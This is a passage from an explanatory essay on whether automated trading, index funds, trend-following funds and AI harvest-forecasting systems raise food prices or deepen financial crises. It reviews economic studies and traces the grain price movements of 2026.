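If the trader then failed, ships could wait in port while creditors argued over who owned the cargo. The investors would also lose money, because a mill won't pay for wheat that never arrives. Those investors might then stop financing other traders. UNCTAD warns that the failure of one large firm could disrupt several food markets and regions at once.

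This is a plausible risk, but UNCTAD doesn't estimate how likely it is. Banks have a legal duty to honour the credit they have promised. Some traders have also drawn on large profits kept in foreign subsidiaries when they needed money, though UNCTAD doubts that they can always reach these funds quickly. ADM's *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies* shows that the company also held $6.2 billion of goods valued at market prices at the end of 2025. If a trader did fail, another company could buy its ships and silos.

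### What UNCTAD's 75% measures

UNCTAD's most widely repeated figure is that large food traders get more than 75% of their money from finance. Its report calls this a share of "revenues", but its press release says "income". UNCTAD's web summary, *Over 90% of global trade now depends on finance*, adds that the income comes from financial operations, "not from moving wheat".

The difference matters because a grain trader's revenue is much larger than its profit. If it buys wheat at $240 a tonne and sells it at $250, its revenue is $250 a tonne and its profit is at most $10. The report's data come from the accounts of six companies and show derivatives as a share of total revenue. The average share between 2018 and 2024 ranged from 51% at Cargill to 86% at Glencore. The word "income" is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean profit.

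Most of this revenue also seems to come from selling real goods. A contract to deliver wheat in March at a price agreed today counts as a derivative in the accounts, because its value changes with the price of wheat until delivery. On delivery, the seller records the whole sale price as derivative revenue. ADM says this category consists mainly of such forward sales. In 2024 the category made up $61.2 billion of the company's $85.5 billion revenue, or 72%, the same share that UNCTAD gives for ADM's "financial intermediation". The *Fair Value Measurements* note in Bunge's accounts also classes forward purchases and sales of commodities as derivatives.

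The figure therefore doesn't show that traders earn three quarters of their profit from finance, or that they no longer earn their living by trading wheat. UNCTAD's evidence about their borrowing is stronger and doesn't depend on this figure.

### What would make an algorithmic crash last?

A crash started by software would cause a long crisis only if several protections failed in a row. Prices would have to stay low after the programs stopped selling, either because investors with cash were too frightened to buy or because the crash had exposed real losses. The losses would also have to fall on institutions with a lot of debt. A pension fund that owns shares outright can wait for prices to recover, but a bank whose largest borrowers have just failed may have to stop lending to shops and factories. Finally, the authorities would have to act too late or do too little.

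It is easier to imagine trading software worsening a crisis than starting one. Suppose automated selling deepens a recession enough to lower African incomes by another 0.5% for a year. At the rates Friedman and Schady found, about 5,000 to 7,000 more infants would die. The 0.5% is invented, and nobody has measured how much trading software adds to a recession, but the calculation shows that even a small effect could matter if it lasted.

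Central banks can stop much of the forced selling. They can lend cash to sound banks that accept bonds as security, or buy the bonds themselves, as the Federal Reserve did in March 2020. Deposit insurance works earlier, by removing the reason for a bank run. American deposit insurance covers savers up to $250,000 per bank, so someone with $20,000 has nothing to gain by withdrawing it before others do, even if an AI agent manages the account. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank, which suffered a run in 2023, was above the limit. After the run, the American authorities guaranteed all of the bank's deposits and offered other banks emergency loans, and no recession followed.

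These tools protect some parts of the chain much better than others. Deposit insurance doesn't cover hedge funds or the credit that grain traders need. Central banks can supply money but can't make worthless loans good. Each can also create only its own currency, so a country that needs dollars for wheat has to earn them, borrow them or use its reserves. By the end of 2008 the Federal Reserve had agreed to lend dollars on request to 14 other central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, but to none in Africa.

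Governments and donors can still save lives after financial safeguards have failed. During Peru's crisis in the late 1980s, public spending on health fell by more than half, and people used health services less. In Indonesia in 1997–98, the government cut health spending much less, and foreign donors made up the shortfall. Infant mortality seems to have risen far more sharply in Peru, and Friedman and Schady cite research suggesting that the difference in health spending was part of the reason.

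## How could automated trading raise the price of food?

A financial crash harms poor families indirectly, through lost wages and government budgets, while trading in food futures could harm them more directly by raising the price of grain. A fund that buys wheat futures almost always sells the contract before delivery, so it doesn't take any wheat off the market. Its trades can make bread more expensive only if people who buy, sell or store real grain respond to the futures price.

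### How a futures price reaches the silo

Anyone who needs wheat in three months can buy a futures contract now, or buy wheat today and store it. Storing wheat costs money, both for space in a silo and for interest on the money tied up in the grain. It also has a benefit, because a mill with its own stock can keep working when a ship is late. Economists call this benefit the convenience yield. An extra tonne brings almost none when silos are full and a great deal when grain is scarce. Since buyers can choose between the two methods, their prices stay linked:

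futures price = spot price + interest + storage cost − convenience yield.

*The Simple Economics of Commodity Price Speculation* (Knittel and Pindyck, 2013) shows that if this relation failed, a trader could make a profit without risk.

Suppose wheat costs €200 a tonne, stocks are plentiful, and interest and storage for three months cost €6. With a convenience yield of almost zero, the futures price is €206. Funds then buy futures and push the futures price to €216. A merchant can buy a tonne for €200, pay €6 to keep it, and sell a futures contract at €216, for a certain profit of €10. Other merchants do the same, and their buying raises the spot price. If the funds buy enough to hold the futures price at €216, the profit disappears once the spot price reaches €210, 5% more than before.

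When merchants store grain, they withhold it from people who would otherwise have used it. If the elasticity of demand is −0.1, a 5% rise in price cuts consumption by 0.5%, so merchants must have withheld about that much. The world uses 2,974 million tonnes of cereals a year, according to UN figures in Capital's *Küresel gıda fiyatları Kasım'da üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*. To keep the price of all cereals 5% higher for three months, merchants would have to store about 3.7 million tonnes.

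Merchants would also have to keep adding to their stores, because, as Knittel and Pindyck point out, the spot price stays high only while stocks are growing. In the example, merchants have to store another 0.5% of consumption every month, and the funds have to keep buying the futures that the merchants sell. When the funds stop, the price of wheat returns to €200, then falls below that for a while as the merchants empty their silos. The gap can also close without any rise in the price of wheat, if silos fill up and their owners raise the rent by €10 a tonne.

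### Looking for the missing grain

Naked Capitalism's *Why the Krugman “I See No Commodities Speculation” Analysis is Flawed* (2011) quotes a 2008 post in which the economist Paul Krugman argued that speculation can raise a commodity's spot price only by reducing the amount that reaches consumers, usually because investors hoard it. If speculation were raising the price, he reasoned, stocks would grow and futures would cost more than the commodity itself, since otherwise hoarding wouldn't pay. He saw neither sign in the oil market of 2008, according to Econlib (2008).

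Knittel and Pindyck turned the test into a calculation. If neither supply nor demand has shifted for other reasons, then roughly

% change in price = % change in (production ÷ consumption) ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

with both elasticities written as positive numbers. Oil rose from about $60 a barrel in 2007 to about $130 in 2008. With elasticities of 0.2, speculation could have caused this only if American stocks had grown by 168 million barrels a month, enough to double commercial stocks in less than two months. In fact, commercial stocks fell by 28 million barrels over the whole of 2007 and rose by 55 million over 2008. Knittel and Pindyck concluded that speculation couldn't explain the sharp changes in the oil price, unless supply and demand hardly respond to price at all.

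That exception matters more for food, because people cut back on other things before they eat less. In a preliminary paper, *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012) estimated the demand elasticity for calories from staple crops at only −0.05. Farmers can produce little more until the next harvest, so for prices to rise 5%, merchants would have to store only an extra 0.25% of consumption, or less than 2 million tonnes of cereals over three months. Nobody could find that amount in the statistics, where routine revisions can be larger. Between November and December 2026, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) raised its forecast of the growth in world cereal stocks from 17.2 million tonnes to about 20 million.

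A doubling of the price would be much easier to detect. With the same elasticity, merchants would have to store about 25 million tonnes in three months, more than the FAO expects stocks to grow in the whole season. The test can therefore show that speculation did not cause a doubling in grain prices, but it can't rule out an effect of a few percent.

After a harvest or two, farmers also respond to higher prices by growing more. Berry and his co-authors put the supply elasticity at 0.11, so keeping prices 5% higher would mean taking about 0.8% of production off the market each year. Roberts and Schlenker's *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities* predicted that America's ethanol rules, which require about 5% of the calories from the world's four main crops, would raise food prices by about 30%. Ethanol plants can keep prices high year after year because they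 use up the grain, whereas a merchant eventually has to sell it.

### Why stocks can mislead

Stocks can grow for reasons other than speculation. The increase the FAO forecast in November was mainly wheat that Russia and Ukraine couldn't export, according to WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026). Stocks can also fall while speculators are hoarding. If a drought would have reduced stocks by 20 million tonnes but hoarding limits the fall to 15 million, the statistics show only a decline.

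Some stocks never appear in the statistics. Naked Capitalism's *Krugman, Commodity Prices, and Speculators* (2011) objects that traders can store oil in places the official figures don't cover, and Econlib adds that a producer can leave it in the ground. Harvested grain has to be stored somewhere, but that may be in a farmer's barn or in sacks under a bed. The difference between futures and spot prices isn't a reliable sign of hoarding either, because nobody can observe the convenience yield directly. The writer Steve Randy Waldman, whom Econlib quotes, said he could explain hoarding at any set of futures prices by assuming a large enough convenience yield.

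Other critics think speculators can raise food prices without any hoarding. Bright Green's *Krugman misses the mark on food speculation* (2011) argues that this is possible because merchants base their prices on the futures market. Suppose a merchant sees futures jump and raises the price of wheat from €200 to €210. If customers buy 0.5% less, the unsold wheat stays in the merchant's silo, so stocks grow even though nobody meant to hoard. But if customers buy just as much bread and spend less on clothes, no grain is left over, and the merchant has no reason to lower the price until a competitor does.

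Buyers may also treat futures prices as information. Knittel and Pindyck cite a theoretical paper by Sockin and Xiong in which manufacturers take a higher futures price as a sign that the world economy is growing, and so order more of the commodity. Their orders raise the spot price without any increase in stocks. The stocks test would not detect this effect, though Knittel and Pindyck knew of no evidence that it was large.

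### Index funds

An index fund buys futures on a fixed list of commodities so that its customers gain when prices rise. According to Ann Berg's chapter in Prakash, about $2 of every $100 a customer puts in pays the yearly fee of the firm selling the fund, $8 goes to the deposit required for trading futures, and $90 goes into US government debt. Before the contracts come due for delivery, the fund sells them and buys contracts with later delivery dates.

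The fund buys when customers send it money, regardless of the harvest. If a lot of money arrives at once, it can push up futures prices, and merchants may then start storing grain, as in the example. In November 2010, swap dealers, the financial firms through which much of this money enters the market, held 37% of all bought positions in Chicago wheat and 20% in maize, and had sold almost nothing. But a fund that has already invested its money only replaces old contracts with new ones, so it affects prices much less than a growing fund does.

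Index funds also buy the futures that farmers and merchants sell as hedges, and Berg cites researchers who consider the funds useful for that reason. But she reports that as fund activity grew, Chicago wheat futures stopped converging with the price of actual wheat. Futures protect farmers and millers less well when this happens, although the gap also means that high futures prices aren't fully reaching the grain market.

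Index funds don't need AI, because a person with a calculator could follow their rules. Finding out whether they raised food prices in practice requires examining past price rises.

### Trend followers

A trend-following fund buys after prices have risen and sells after they have fallen. This can push a price well past the level that the news justifies. Suppose a poor harvest justifies a rise in wheat from €200 to €210. Trend followers notice the rise, and their buying adds half that amount, or €5. They react to that rise by adding another €2.50, then €1.25, and so on. The price ends up near €220, having risen twice as much as the harvest justified. If each round of buying added 80% of the last rise instead of half, the price would reach €250.

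The fall can overshoot too. When merchants realise that wheat is worth only €210, they sell until the price falls to that level. Trend followers respond to the €10 fall by selling as well. Their sales lower the price by another €10 in total, so wheat is back at €200 even though the harvest really was poor.

Merchants who know the crop can stop the price rise early by selling at €212 or €215, if they have enough money to wait until they are proved right. But some merchants may store grain instead, because the high futures price lets them make a certain profit by doing so. People would then eat less than the actual shortage requires.

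People also buy when prices rise, and a fund manager could follow that rule by hand. Software makes it easy to apply the rule to dozens of markets at once, without the hesitation a person might feel. It doesn't make funds favour high food prices. El Balad's *صناديق التحوط تتوقع ارتفاع القمح لأول مرة منذ أربع سنوات* reports that hedge funds collectively bet on cheaper wheat, with more Chicago wheat futures sold than bought, from June 2022 until the end of March 2026, when drought and war in the Middle East led them to switch.

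### High-frequency traders

High-frequency firms hold wheat futures too briefly to keep the price high for a season, so they give merchants no reason to store more grain. On calm days, these firms may make hedging slightly cheaper for farmers and millers.

The stronger concern is that trading programs make prices jump. CCSI's *Fast and Furious?*, a commentary from a research centre at Columbia University, mentions that cocoa futures fell 12% in less than a minute in March 2011. It also describes a UN study of how the prices of five commodities and American shares moved within each day. The commodity prices had little or no connection with share prices until the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, but afterwards they tended to rise and fall together. The study suggested that high-frequency trading and new investment in commodities may have been responsible. If programs sell wheat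 because shares are falling, its price changes for reasons unrelated to the crop.

None of this shows an effect on the price of bread. News about the world economy can move both shares and commodities, especially in a financial crisis. Bakers also don't change their prices because of a one-minute price move on an exchange. CCSI itself asks for more research on whether the jumps affect real food prices. The jumps matter most if they last long enough for traders to run out of cash, or if they trigger trades by trend followers.

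### AI systems that forecast the harvest

Instead of analysing past prices, other trading systems estimate soil moisture from satellite images, combine weather models, and search the news for blocked ports or export bans. A commentary in Observer (2026) gives three cases in which such data showed a threat to crops before prices fully responded. In 2023, satellites showed drought damage to Brazil's orange trees, but prices adjusted sharply only when official production forecasts fell. Traders were similarly slow to respond to heat in Vietnam's coffee regions and dry winds in West Africa's cocoa regions. These examples were identified in hindsight, and the commentary doesn't report how often similar signals preceded a normal harvest.

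An early warning can save grain for when people need it most. Suppose people normally use 100 million tonnes of grain every half-year at €200 a tonne, and each 1% less grain raises the price by 10%. The next harvest will leave 4 million tonnes too little for the second half-year. Leaving out the cost of storage, the results are:

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresees the shortage | 100 million tonnes at €200 | 96 million tonnes at €280 |
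| Merchants foresee it and save 2 million tonnes | 98 million tonnes at €240 | 98 million tonnes at €240 |
| Merchants save 2 million tonnes, but the harvest is normal | 98 million tonnes at €240 | 102 million tonnes at €160 |

If the forecast is correct, people pay more at first but avoid the worst of the shortage. They gain more if each further missing tonne raises the price by more than the one before, as it probably does. If the forecast is wrong, people needlessly eat less at first, and the price then collapses.

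In both cases, prices are high and stocks grow during the first half-year. The stocks test can therefore detect speculation, but it can't distinguish useful from harmful speculation until the harvest is in.

The 2026 El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world, is a current example. newmoney's *Γιατί ένα hedge fund ποντάρει στο El Niño* reports that one investment firm wants to raise $500 million to bet on its effect on food prices. In *与百亿私募气象学家聊厄尔尼诺*, 沈 (2026) interviewed Liu Chuanxi, a meteorologist at a Chinese investment fund. Palm oil and sugar prices had already risen, although production figures were not bad, and Liu expected crop damage to appear only after eight to ten months. In November, according to Capital, sugar fell 9.7% after rising for four months, partly because early production in India had increased. Palm oil also slipped because Malaysia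 had produced more than expected. Neither fall shows that the forecasts were wrong, because the harvests that will test them come in 2027.

Better forecasts also help the public less when traders only want to be first. Skai's *Οι traders στρέφονται στην ΑΙ για να προβλέψουν τις καιρικές συνθήκες* describes an AI tool for European energy traders that predicts how the leading weather forecast will change, rather than the weather itself. Its seller claims that the tool gets the direction right about 70% of the time and says it was half a day ahead of the forecast during cold spells in early 2026. In a grain market, a half-day lead could make a trader a lot of money, but it is too short to save any more wheat.

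The benefits also depend on who has the forecast. According to FarmingUK, McKinsey found that analytics and better operations had raised leading commodity traders' profitability by two to five percentage points. Such a gain can come partly from wasting less and partly from knowing more than the seller. A trader who learns of a failing harvest before the farmers do can buy last year's grain from them at the old price. If many traders rely on the same satellite images and similar models, they may all store grain for a shortage that never comes.

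### Expensive food and unpredictable food

High prices and volatile prices are different problems, and they hurt different people. If wheat costs €240 for six months and €160 for the next six, its price is volatile, but it averages €200, which is less than if it had stayed at €240 all year. Index funds that are taking in money are more likely to affect the average price, while trend followers mostly make the swings larger.

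A higher average price hurts people who buy more food than they sell, including city families, landless labourers, and small farmers whose harvest doesn't last the year. The poorest lose most because they spend most of their income on food. Farmers with surplus grain benefit if merchants pass the higher price on to them.

Volatility can hurt farmers even when the average price doesn't change. A farmer who sees wheat at €240 a tonne may borrow money for seed and fertiliser, then have to sell the crop at €160. Berg quotes the economist Jayati Ghosh on farmers who plant sugarcane because the price is high, then find that the price has collapsed by harvest. A large farm can protect itself by selling futures, but someone who grows two tonnes of wheat can't use a 50-tonne contract.

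Poor families can't easily make up for a month of high prices with a month of low ones. CCSI warns that farmers may sell what they own to get through a price shock and become permanently poorer. A family that sells its goat to buy bread when the price is high doesn't get the goat back when the price falls. These harms come from price swings that last for weeks or months, so the fastest trading is the least likely to cause them directly.

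Volatility can also raise the average price. If farmers respond to the risk by planting less, there is less grain to sell. According to Knittel and Pindyck, volatility makes mills and merchants want larger stocks because it raises the cost of scheduling deliveries and avoiding shortages. While they build up those stocks, less grain is left for everyone else.

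## Did it do so in the food price rises of 2007 to 2026?

Grain prices rose steeply in 2007–08, 2010–12 and 2020–22, and wheat and maize climbed again in the summer of 2026. Economists have disagreed for almost twenty years about how much of this speculators caused. Most of their work is about index funds and hedge funds, because the American regulator publishes those groups' positions every week. It doesn't publish what trading programs hold, so researchers know much less about automated trading.

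### The case against the funds

Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, made the best-known accusation to a US Senate committee in May 2008. He said that the money following commodity indices had grown from $13 billion at the end of 2003 to $260 billion in March 2008, while the prices of the 25 commodities in the indices had risen by an average of 183%. He also calculated that these investors' purchases of oil futures had almost matched the increase in China's oil consumption.

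The comparison with China is misleading because China burns the oil it buys, while a fund sells its contracts before delivery. The other figures overstate how much new money arrived, since a 183% rise in prices turns $13 billion into $37 billion without any new investment. Much of the remaining increase was new money that arrived while prices were rising. But rising prices also attract investors, so the timing alone can't show whether the money pushed prices up or followed them.

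An index fund buys its whole list of commodities at once, so its orders should make the prices of unrelated goods rise and fall together. Ke Tang and Wei Xiong looked for this effect in *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities* (2012). They found that the prices of American farm commodities moved increasingly with oil after 2004, and that the change was stronger for those on the two main index lists than for those left off. Commodity prices in China showed no similar change, which counts against the idea that Chinese demand caused it. This is good evidence that the funds affected prices, but because it concerns how prices move together, it is little help in judging whether wheat was 2% or 50% too expensive.

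In *How to Understand High Food Prices* (2010), Christopher Gilbert argued that price booms across many crops come mostly from shared causes, such as economic growth, the money supply and exchange rates. He saw index investment as the main channel through which these forces raised food prices in 2007–08. In a related paper for UNCTAD, however, he estimated that index investment affected farm prices less than energy and metal prices.

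The largest claim comes from Marco Lagi and his co-authors at the New England Complex Systems Institute, in *The Food Crises* (2011). In simplified form, their model of the world food price index is

next change = a × last change − b × (price − price justified by supply and demand) + money moving in from shares and bonds.

The first term represents trend followers. The second pulls the price back towards its justified level, which rises as more maize goes into ethanol. The model follows the actual index closely. Lagi and his co-authors concluded that ethanol caused the gradual rise, and speculators caused the two sharp peaks of 2007–08 and 2010–11.

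The model's close fit to prices is weaker evidence of speculators' influence than it seems, because the model has no data on what they bought and estimates their influence from the shape of the price curve. Droughts and export bans happened around the same two peaks, and because the model omits them, their effects can easily be counted as the effects of trend followers.

Brian Henderson, Neil Pearson and Li Wang found a cleaner test in 2015. Banks sell investors notes whose value depends on a commodity's price, then buy futures to protect themselves. The bank buys the futures on the day it sets the note's terms. It does so because customers want the note, not because it has learned anything about the harvest. Futures prices rose on those days, typically by a fraction of a percent. So purely financial buying can raise a price, though these purchases were much too small to explain a food crisis.

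### Do funds buy before prices rise?

Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders, two American agricultural economists, have tested Masters' claim more often than anyone else. Their usual method is a Granger test, which checks whether one series helps to forecast another. A simple version is

this week's price change = a + b × last week's price change + c × last week's fund purchases + error.

If c is clearly above zero, prices tend to rise after funds buy. In most of the grain tests, c was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. This held even for 2004 and 2005, when index positions in grain grew fastest.

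*Devil or Angel?* (2009) pointed out that the prices of rice and milk rose between 2006 and 2008 although index funds hardly traded them, as did the prices of edible beans and apples for processing, which had no futures market. Cattle and pig prices didn't boom, although index funds held a large share of those contracts. Celso Brunetti, Bahattin Büyükşahin and Jeffrey Harris used confidential daily records for 2005 to 2009, and found in 2016 that hedge funds' trading was associated with lower volatility, while trading by the dealers who serve index investors was largely unrelated to it.

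These results make it hard to believe that funds caused most of the rise, but the tests could easily miss a modest effect. If fund purchases raise the price within minutes, last week's purchases won't predict this week's price change. If other traders see the purchases coming and buy first, the price rises before the funds buy.

Small effects are also hard to detect among ordinary price movements. If funds added 0.1% to the price of wheat in each week that they bought, two years of steady buying would make it about 11% more expensive. But wheat prices often move by 4% in a week for other reasons. A researcher who compared 100 weeks of fund buying with 100 other weeks should expect the average weekly price changes to differ by about 0.6 percentage points by chance, which is six times the effect. Detecting the 0.1% reliably would require almost 500 years of data.

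The market comparison also has weaknesses. Grains compete for the same fields and buyers, so if funds raised the price of maize, farmers would plant fewer beans, and beans would become more expensive even if no fund bought them. Price rises in apples and milk are harder to explain this way. Rice is the strongest counterexample, because its price roughly tripled within months in 2008 while export bans and panic buying by governments spread through Asia.

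### Why some researchers compare two prices

A drought or a fall in the dollar moves the price of wheat for every delivery date. To remove these shared price changes, researchers look at the spread, the difference between the prices of two contracts on the same crop, such as September and December wheat.

Index funds are convenient to study because they all switch to later contracts within the same few days, on a published schedule. Yiqun Mou found in 2010 that this widened the spread between the old contract and the new one, and that traders who made the same switch a few days earlier profited at the funds' expense. This cost index investors an average of 3.6% a year. Funds therefore move prices when their orders are large and predictable. A wider spread also gives merchants more reason to hold grain back, because they can earn more by selling it later.

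Tests based on spreads miss the opposite kind of price effect from the one the Granger test misses. If new money raises the prices of September and December wheat by the same 10%, the spread barely changes, so the test doesn't detect the increase even though families pay 10% more.

Some odd price differences have more ordinary causes. Ann Berg linked the gap between the prices of Chicago wheat futures and actual wheat to the growth of fund activity. In 2015, Philip Garcia, Scott Irwin and Aaron Smith traced it to the exchange's own rules. A buyer taking delivery received a certificate and paid a fixed storage fee, which had fallen below the real cost of storing grain. Buyers therefore kept the certificates instead of collecting the wheat, which kept futures too expensive. The gap shrank after the exchange let the fee change with market conditions.

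### Can anyone separate the programs from the people?

Chicago opened daytime electronic trading in grain futures in August 2006. Index investment was growing rapidly at the time, and prices rose sharply soon afterwards. A simple comparison of the years before and after can't separate the effects of trading programs, index funds and failed harvests.

David Bicchetti and Nicolas Maystre of UNCTAD tried to get around this in 2012 by comparing prices over very short intervals, from an hour down to a single second. In this study, which CCSI described, they used prices from 1997 to 2011 and found that commodities and American shares began to move together in 2008 and were still doing so when the data ended. News about a wheat crop and news about share prices rarely arrive in the same second, so they suspected trading programs.

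Geetesh Bhardwaj, Gary Gorton and Geert Rouwenhorst found in 2015 that the link between commodities and shares had strengthened during the financial crisis and then weakened, while automated trading in grain was still growing. If programs alone had created the link, it should have strengthened as automation spread. Programs probably do carry price changes from one market to another within seconds, but the crisis also gave people a reason to trade both markets together.

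A second approach estimates what share of price moves are reactions to earlier price moves. Filimonov, Bicchetti, Maystre and Sornette (2014) used a model that seismologists also use for aftershocks, in which each price move triggers n further moves on average. If n is 0.7, a price move caused by news leads to 0.7 more moves, then 0.49, then 0.34, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 further moves. This means 70% of all moves are reactions to earlier moves, and the rest come from outside the market.

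For maize, wheat, soybeans, sugar and oil, they estimated that the share of price moves that were aftershocks rose from 20–30% in the mid-2000s to at least 60–70% by 2012. These percentages count moves of any size within windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so they do not mean that most of the price of food had lost its connection to supply and demand. For example, a price that ticks up and down twenty times and ends where it began adds twenty moves to the count without making bread more expensive.

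The rise may also be partly a result of how it was measured. In 2013, Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud applied a similar model to American share-index futures, but allowed a price move to have effects for much longer. They found that the share of aftershocks was close to 100% and had been since 1998. They took this to mean that traders had always reacted to one another, and that computers made the reactions fast enough to show up in short windows. Filimonov and Sornette disputed these estimates, which depend heavily on how researchers fit the model.

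More direct studies of electronic grain trading are fairly reassuring. Xiaoyang Wang, Philip Garcia and Scott Irwin found in 2014 that the gap between buying and selling prices in electronic maize futures was usually close to the smallest step the exchange allowed, so hedging was cheap. Since 2013 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published its main crop reports while markets are open, so fast programs can react first. Michael Adjemian and Irwin found in 2018 that prices swung sharply after a release but soon settled. The USDA ended journalists' early access to the reports in 2018 because traders could get the figures from news agencies about two seconds before everyone else. A lead that short mostly transfers money from slow traders to fast ones.

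Food price crises can also happen without automated trading. Wheat more than tripled in price between mid-1972 and early 1974, after bad harvests and very large Soviet purchases. People in a trading pit set those prices. So far nobody has shown that automation made a food price crisis measurably worse.

### Harvests, fuel and export bans

The evidence for other causes is clearer. In *Will the Iran crisis lead to another round of food price spikes?*, Arita and Glauber (2026) compare four periods and find that the largest rises came when several causes acted together.

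| | 2007–08 | 2010–12 | 2020–22 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvests | Droughts in Australia, poor crops in North America | Droughts around the Black Sea and in North America | Poor crops in Brazil and North America | Mostly favourable |
| Demand | American ethanol, growing Chinese imports | Ethanol levelling off | China rebuilding its pig herds | Slow growth |
| Low point of the dollar index | About 71 | About 73 | About 89 | About 99–100 |
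| Trade | Export bans in over a dozen countries | Russian grain ban | Invasion of Ukraine | Fertiliser stuck in the Gulf |

Traders price grain in dollars, so when the dollar falls, grain becomes cheaper for most importers and they buy more. Expensive oil raises the cost of diesel and fertiliser, and makes it more profitable to turn maize into fuel. Low stocks make all these pressures on prices worse. When silos are full, stored grain can make up for a bad harvest, but when they are nearly empty, people have to eat less, and the price must rise until they do.

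Arita and Glauber cite estimates that export bans and similar policies caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices in 2007–08 and 30% of the rise in wheat prices. The role of biofuels is more disputed. American ethanol rules added about 100 million tonnes a year to demand for maize. Donald Mitchell of the World Bank attributed 70–75% of the rise in food prices between 2002 and 2008 to biofuels and their consequences, in which he included low stocks, export bans and speculation. Mark Rosegrant, at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), estimated that biofuels caused 30% of the rise in grain prices from 2000 to 2007, and a larger share of the rise in maize prices.

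Subtracting these shares from 100% doesn't give the share caused by speculation, because the causes can amplify each other. Suppose a drought or an export ban alone would raise prices by 10%, but both together raise them by 40% because stocks run out. Without the ban, the rise would have been 30 points smaller, so the ban caused 75% of it. By the same reasoning, the drought also caused 75%, and the two shares add up to 150%. Speculation might also contribute to the other causes, for example by frightening a government into banning exports.

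Joseph Janzen, Colin Carter, Aaron Smith and Michael Adjemian attributed little of the movement in wheat prices from 1991 to 2011 to speculators. In *Deconstructing Wheat Price Spikes* (2014), published by the USDA, they used one model to separate price movements linked to the world economy, other commodities and speculative storage from those specific to wheat. Supply and demand for wheat itself explained most of the spikes.

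Money did rush into food markets in 2022. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, found that two large agricultural funds took in $1.2 billion by April, compared with $197 million in all of 2021. But Russia and Ukraine had supplied 29% of the world's wheat exports, and buyers couldn't know whether any of their wheat would leave port. Prices fell within months, once sanctions exempted food and a deal reopened Ukraine's ports.

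### Spring 2026: dear fertiliser, cheap grain

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a useful test. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and energy and fertiliser prices rose sharply. By early April, urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser, cost about 40% more. Wheat and maize prices had risen only about 6% and soybean prices less than 3%, while rice prices had fallen.

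If funds and trading programs had tied grain firmly to oil, grain prices should have risen much further. Speculators had plenty of room to buy, since money managers held more bets on falling grain prices than on rising ones in early February, according to CME Group's *soybean and corn futures traded lower ahead of usda report* (2026). Some switched to betting on a rise in March, but ample supplies held prices down, and the Gulf exports almost no grain. Part of the small rise in grain prices had another cause, since the Food Security Portal (2026) links a 4.3% rise in wheat prices in March to fears of drought in the United States.

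In May, AMIS (2026), an information service run by UN agencies and the governments of large farming countries, still considered the closure "less a food security crisis than a sustained challenge to farm profitability". But less fertiliser means smaller harvests later, so the closure could hurt consumers in 2027 even without speculation.

### The summer rise

In June, speculators were again betting heavily on cheaper wheat. On 9 June they had sold 84,935 more Chicago wheat contracts than they had bought, according to 每日经济新闻's *CFTC：CBOT小麦投机者将净空头头寸增加9083手* (2026). CME Group's *corn futures slip as ending stocks run 47 above average* (2026) describes a glut of maize later that month.

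IFPRI's *Tensions in the Black Sea and regional droughts spark rising global wheat prices* (2026) reports that wheat prices were almost 25% above their January level by about the end of July. Missiles had hit Odesa's ports, drones had nearly stopped shipping through the Kerch Strait, and shipments out of the Black Sea were down more than 40% on a year earlier. Russia and Ukraine had accounted for about 32% of the wheat trade. Drought had also damaged crops elsewhere. The USDA expected the seven largest exporters to harvest 11% less wheat, and the United States alone 26% less.

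A rough calculation shows that the smaller harvest could explain the whole rise. In April the FAO expected world wheat production to fall by about 3%. If stocks covered half the loss, people would have to use 1.5% less. With a demand elasticity of −0.1, the price would rise about 15%, and with −0.05, about 30%. The actual rise of nearly 25% lies between the two, even without counting the effect of the blocked ports. But the calculation is too rough to rule out that speculators added five percentage points.

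Funds bought while the price was climbing. In early September, a broker quoted in AgUpdate's *Wheat* put their position in Chicago wheat at 14,700 contracts bought, the largest since June 2022. The contract for December delivery peaked at $7.95 a bushel (about 27 kg), according to *What will it take to help wheat futures rally in 2027?* (Blohm, 2026). Then the price fell and the funds sold.

| 2026 | December wheat in Chicago, per bushel | Speculators' net position in Chicago wheat |
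|---|---|---|
| 9 June | – | 84,935 contracts sold |
| Early September | $7.47 | 14,700 bought |
| Early November | $6.06 | 75,000 sold |
| Late November | $5.77 | about 97,000 sold |

The November figures come from the same broker, also in AgUpdate, and the last is an estimate. From June to September, speculators bought about 100,000 more contracts than they sold, equal to 13.6 million tonnes of wheat on paper. Much of this was buying back contracts they had sold earlier. A speculator who has sold wheat at $6 loses money as the price rises, and may have to buy to limit the loss, which pushes the price up further. This works like a fire sale in reverse, and a program with a fixed loss limit would buy automatically.

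The fall in wheat prices is more relevant to speculation than the rise. Wheat fell 27% between its peak and late November, although the drought's damage was already done. Morningstar's *Wheat Futures Drop as Funds Keep Shedding Long Positions* (2026) reports that wheat fell 2.3% on 21 October as traders closed positions after an American envoy met Vladimir Putin. Odesa's ports were still blocked, and one consultancy expected Ukraine's grain exports to fall by 5.1 million tonnes. The summer price had evidently included a premium for the risk that things would get worse.

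Such a premium can be reasonable. A miller who fears a blockade will pay extra to be sure of having wheat, just as a homeowner pays for fire insurance in a year without a fire. Supplies also improved, and karpatalja.ma's *A FAO élelmiszerár-indexe visszaesett októberben a csökkenő kereslet hatására* (2026) lists weak demand from importers and better prospects in Argentina among the reasons for October's fall. We can't tell from weekly positions how much of the premium was reasonable caution and how much was trend following.

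### Record bets on maize

Maize is a better candidate for a speculative overshoot. By early September, funds had bought an estimated record 491,000 more contracts than they had sold, according to AgUpdate's *Corn*. Those extra contracts covered maize equal to about 15% of the American harvest. Two analysts interviewed for White's (2026) *Commodity markets expected to remain volatile as funds hold record long positions* warned farmers to expect volatile prices for as long as funds held so much. International maize prices reached a three-year high that month, even though the season had begun with talk of a glut.

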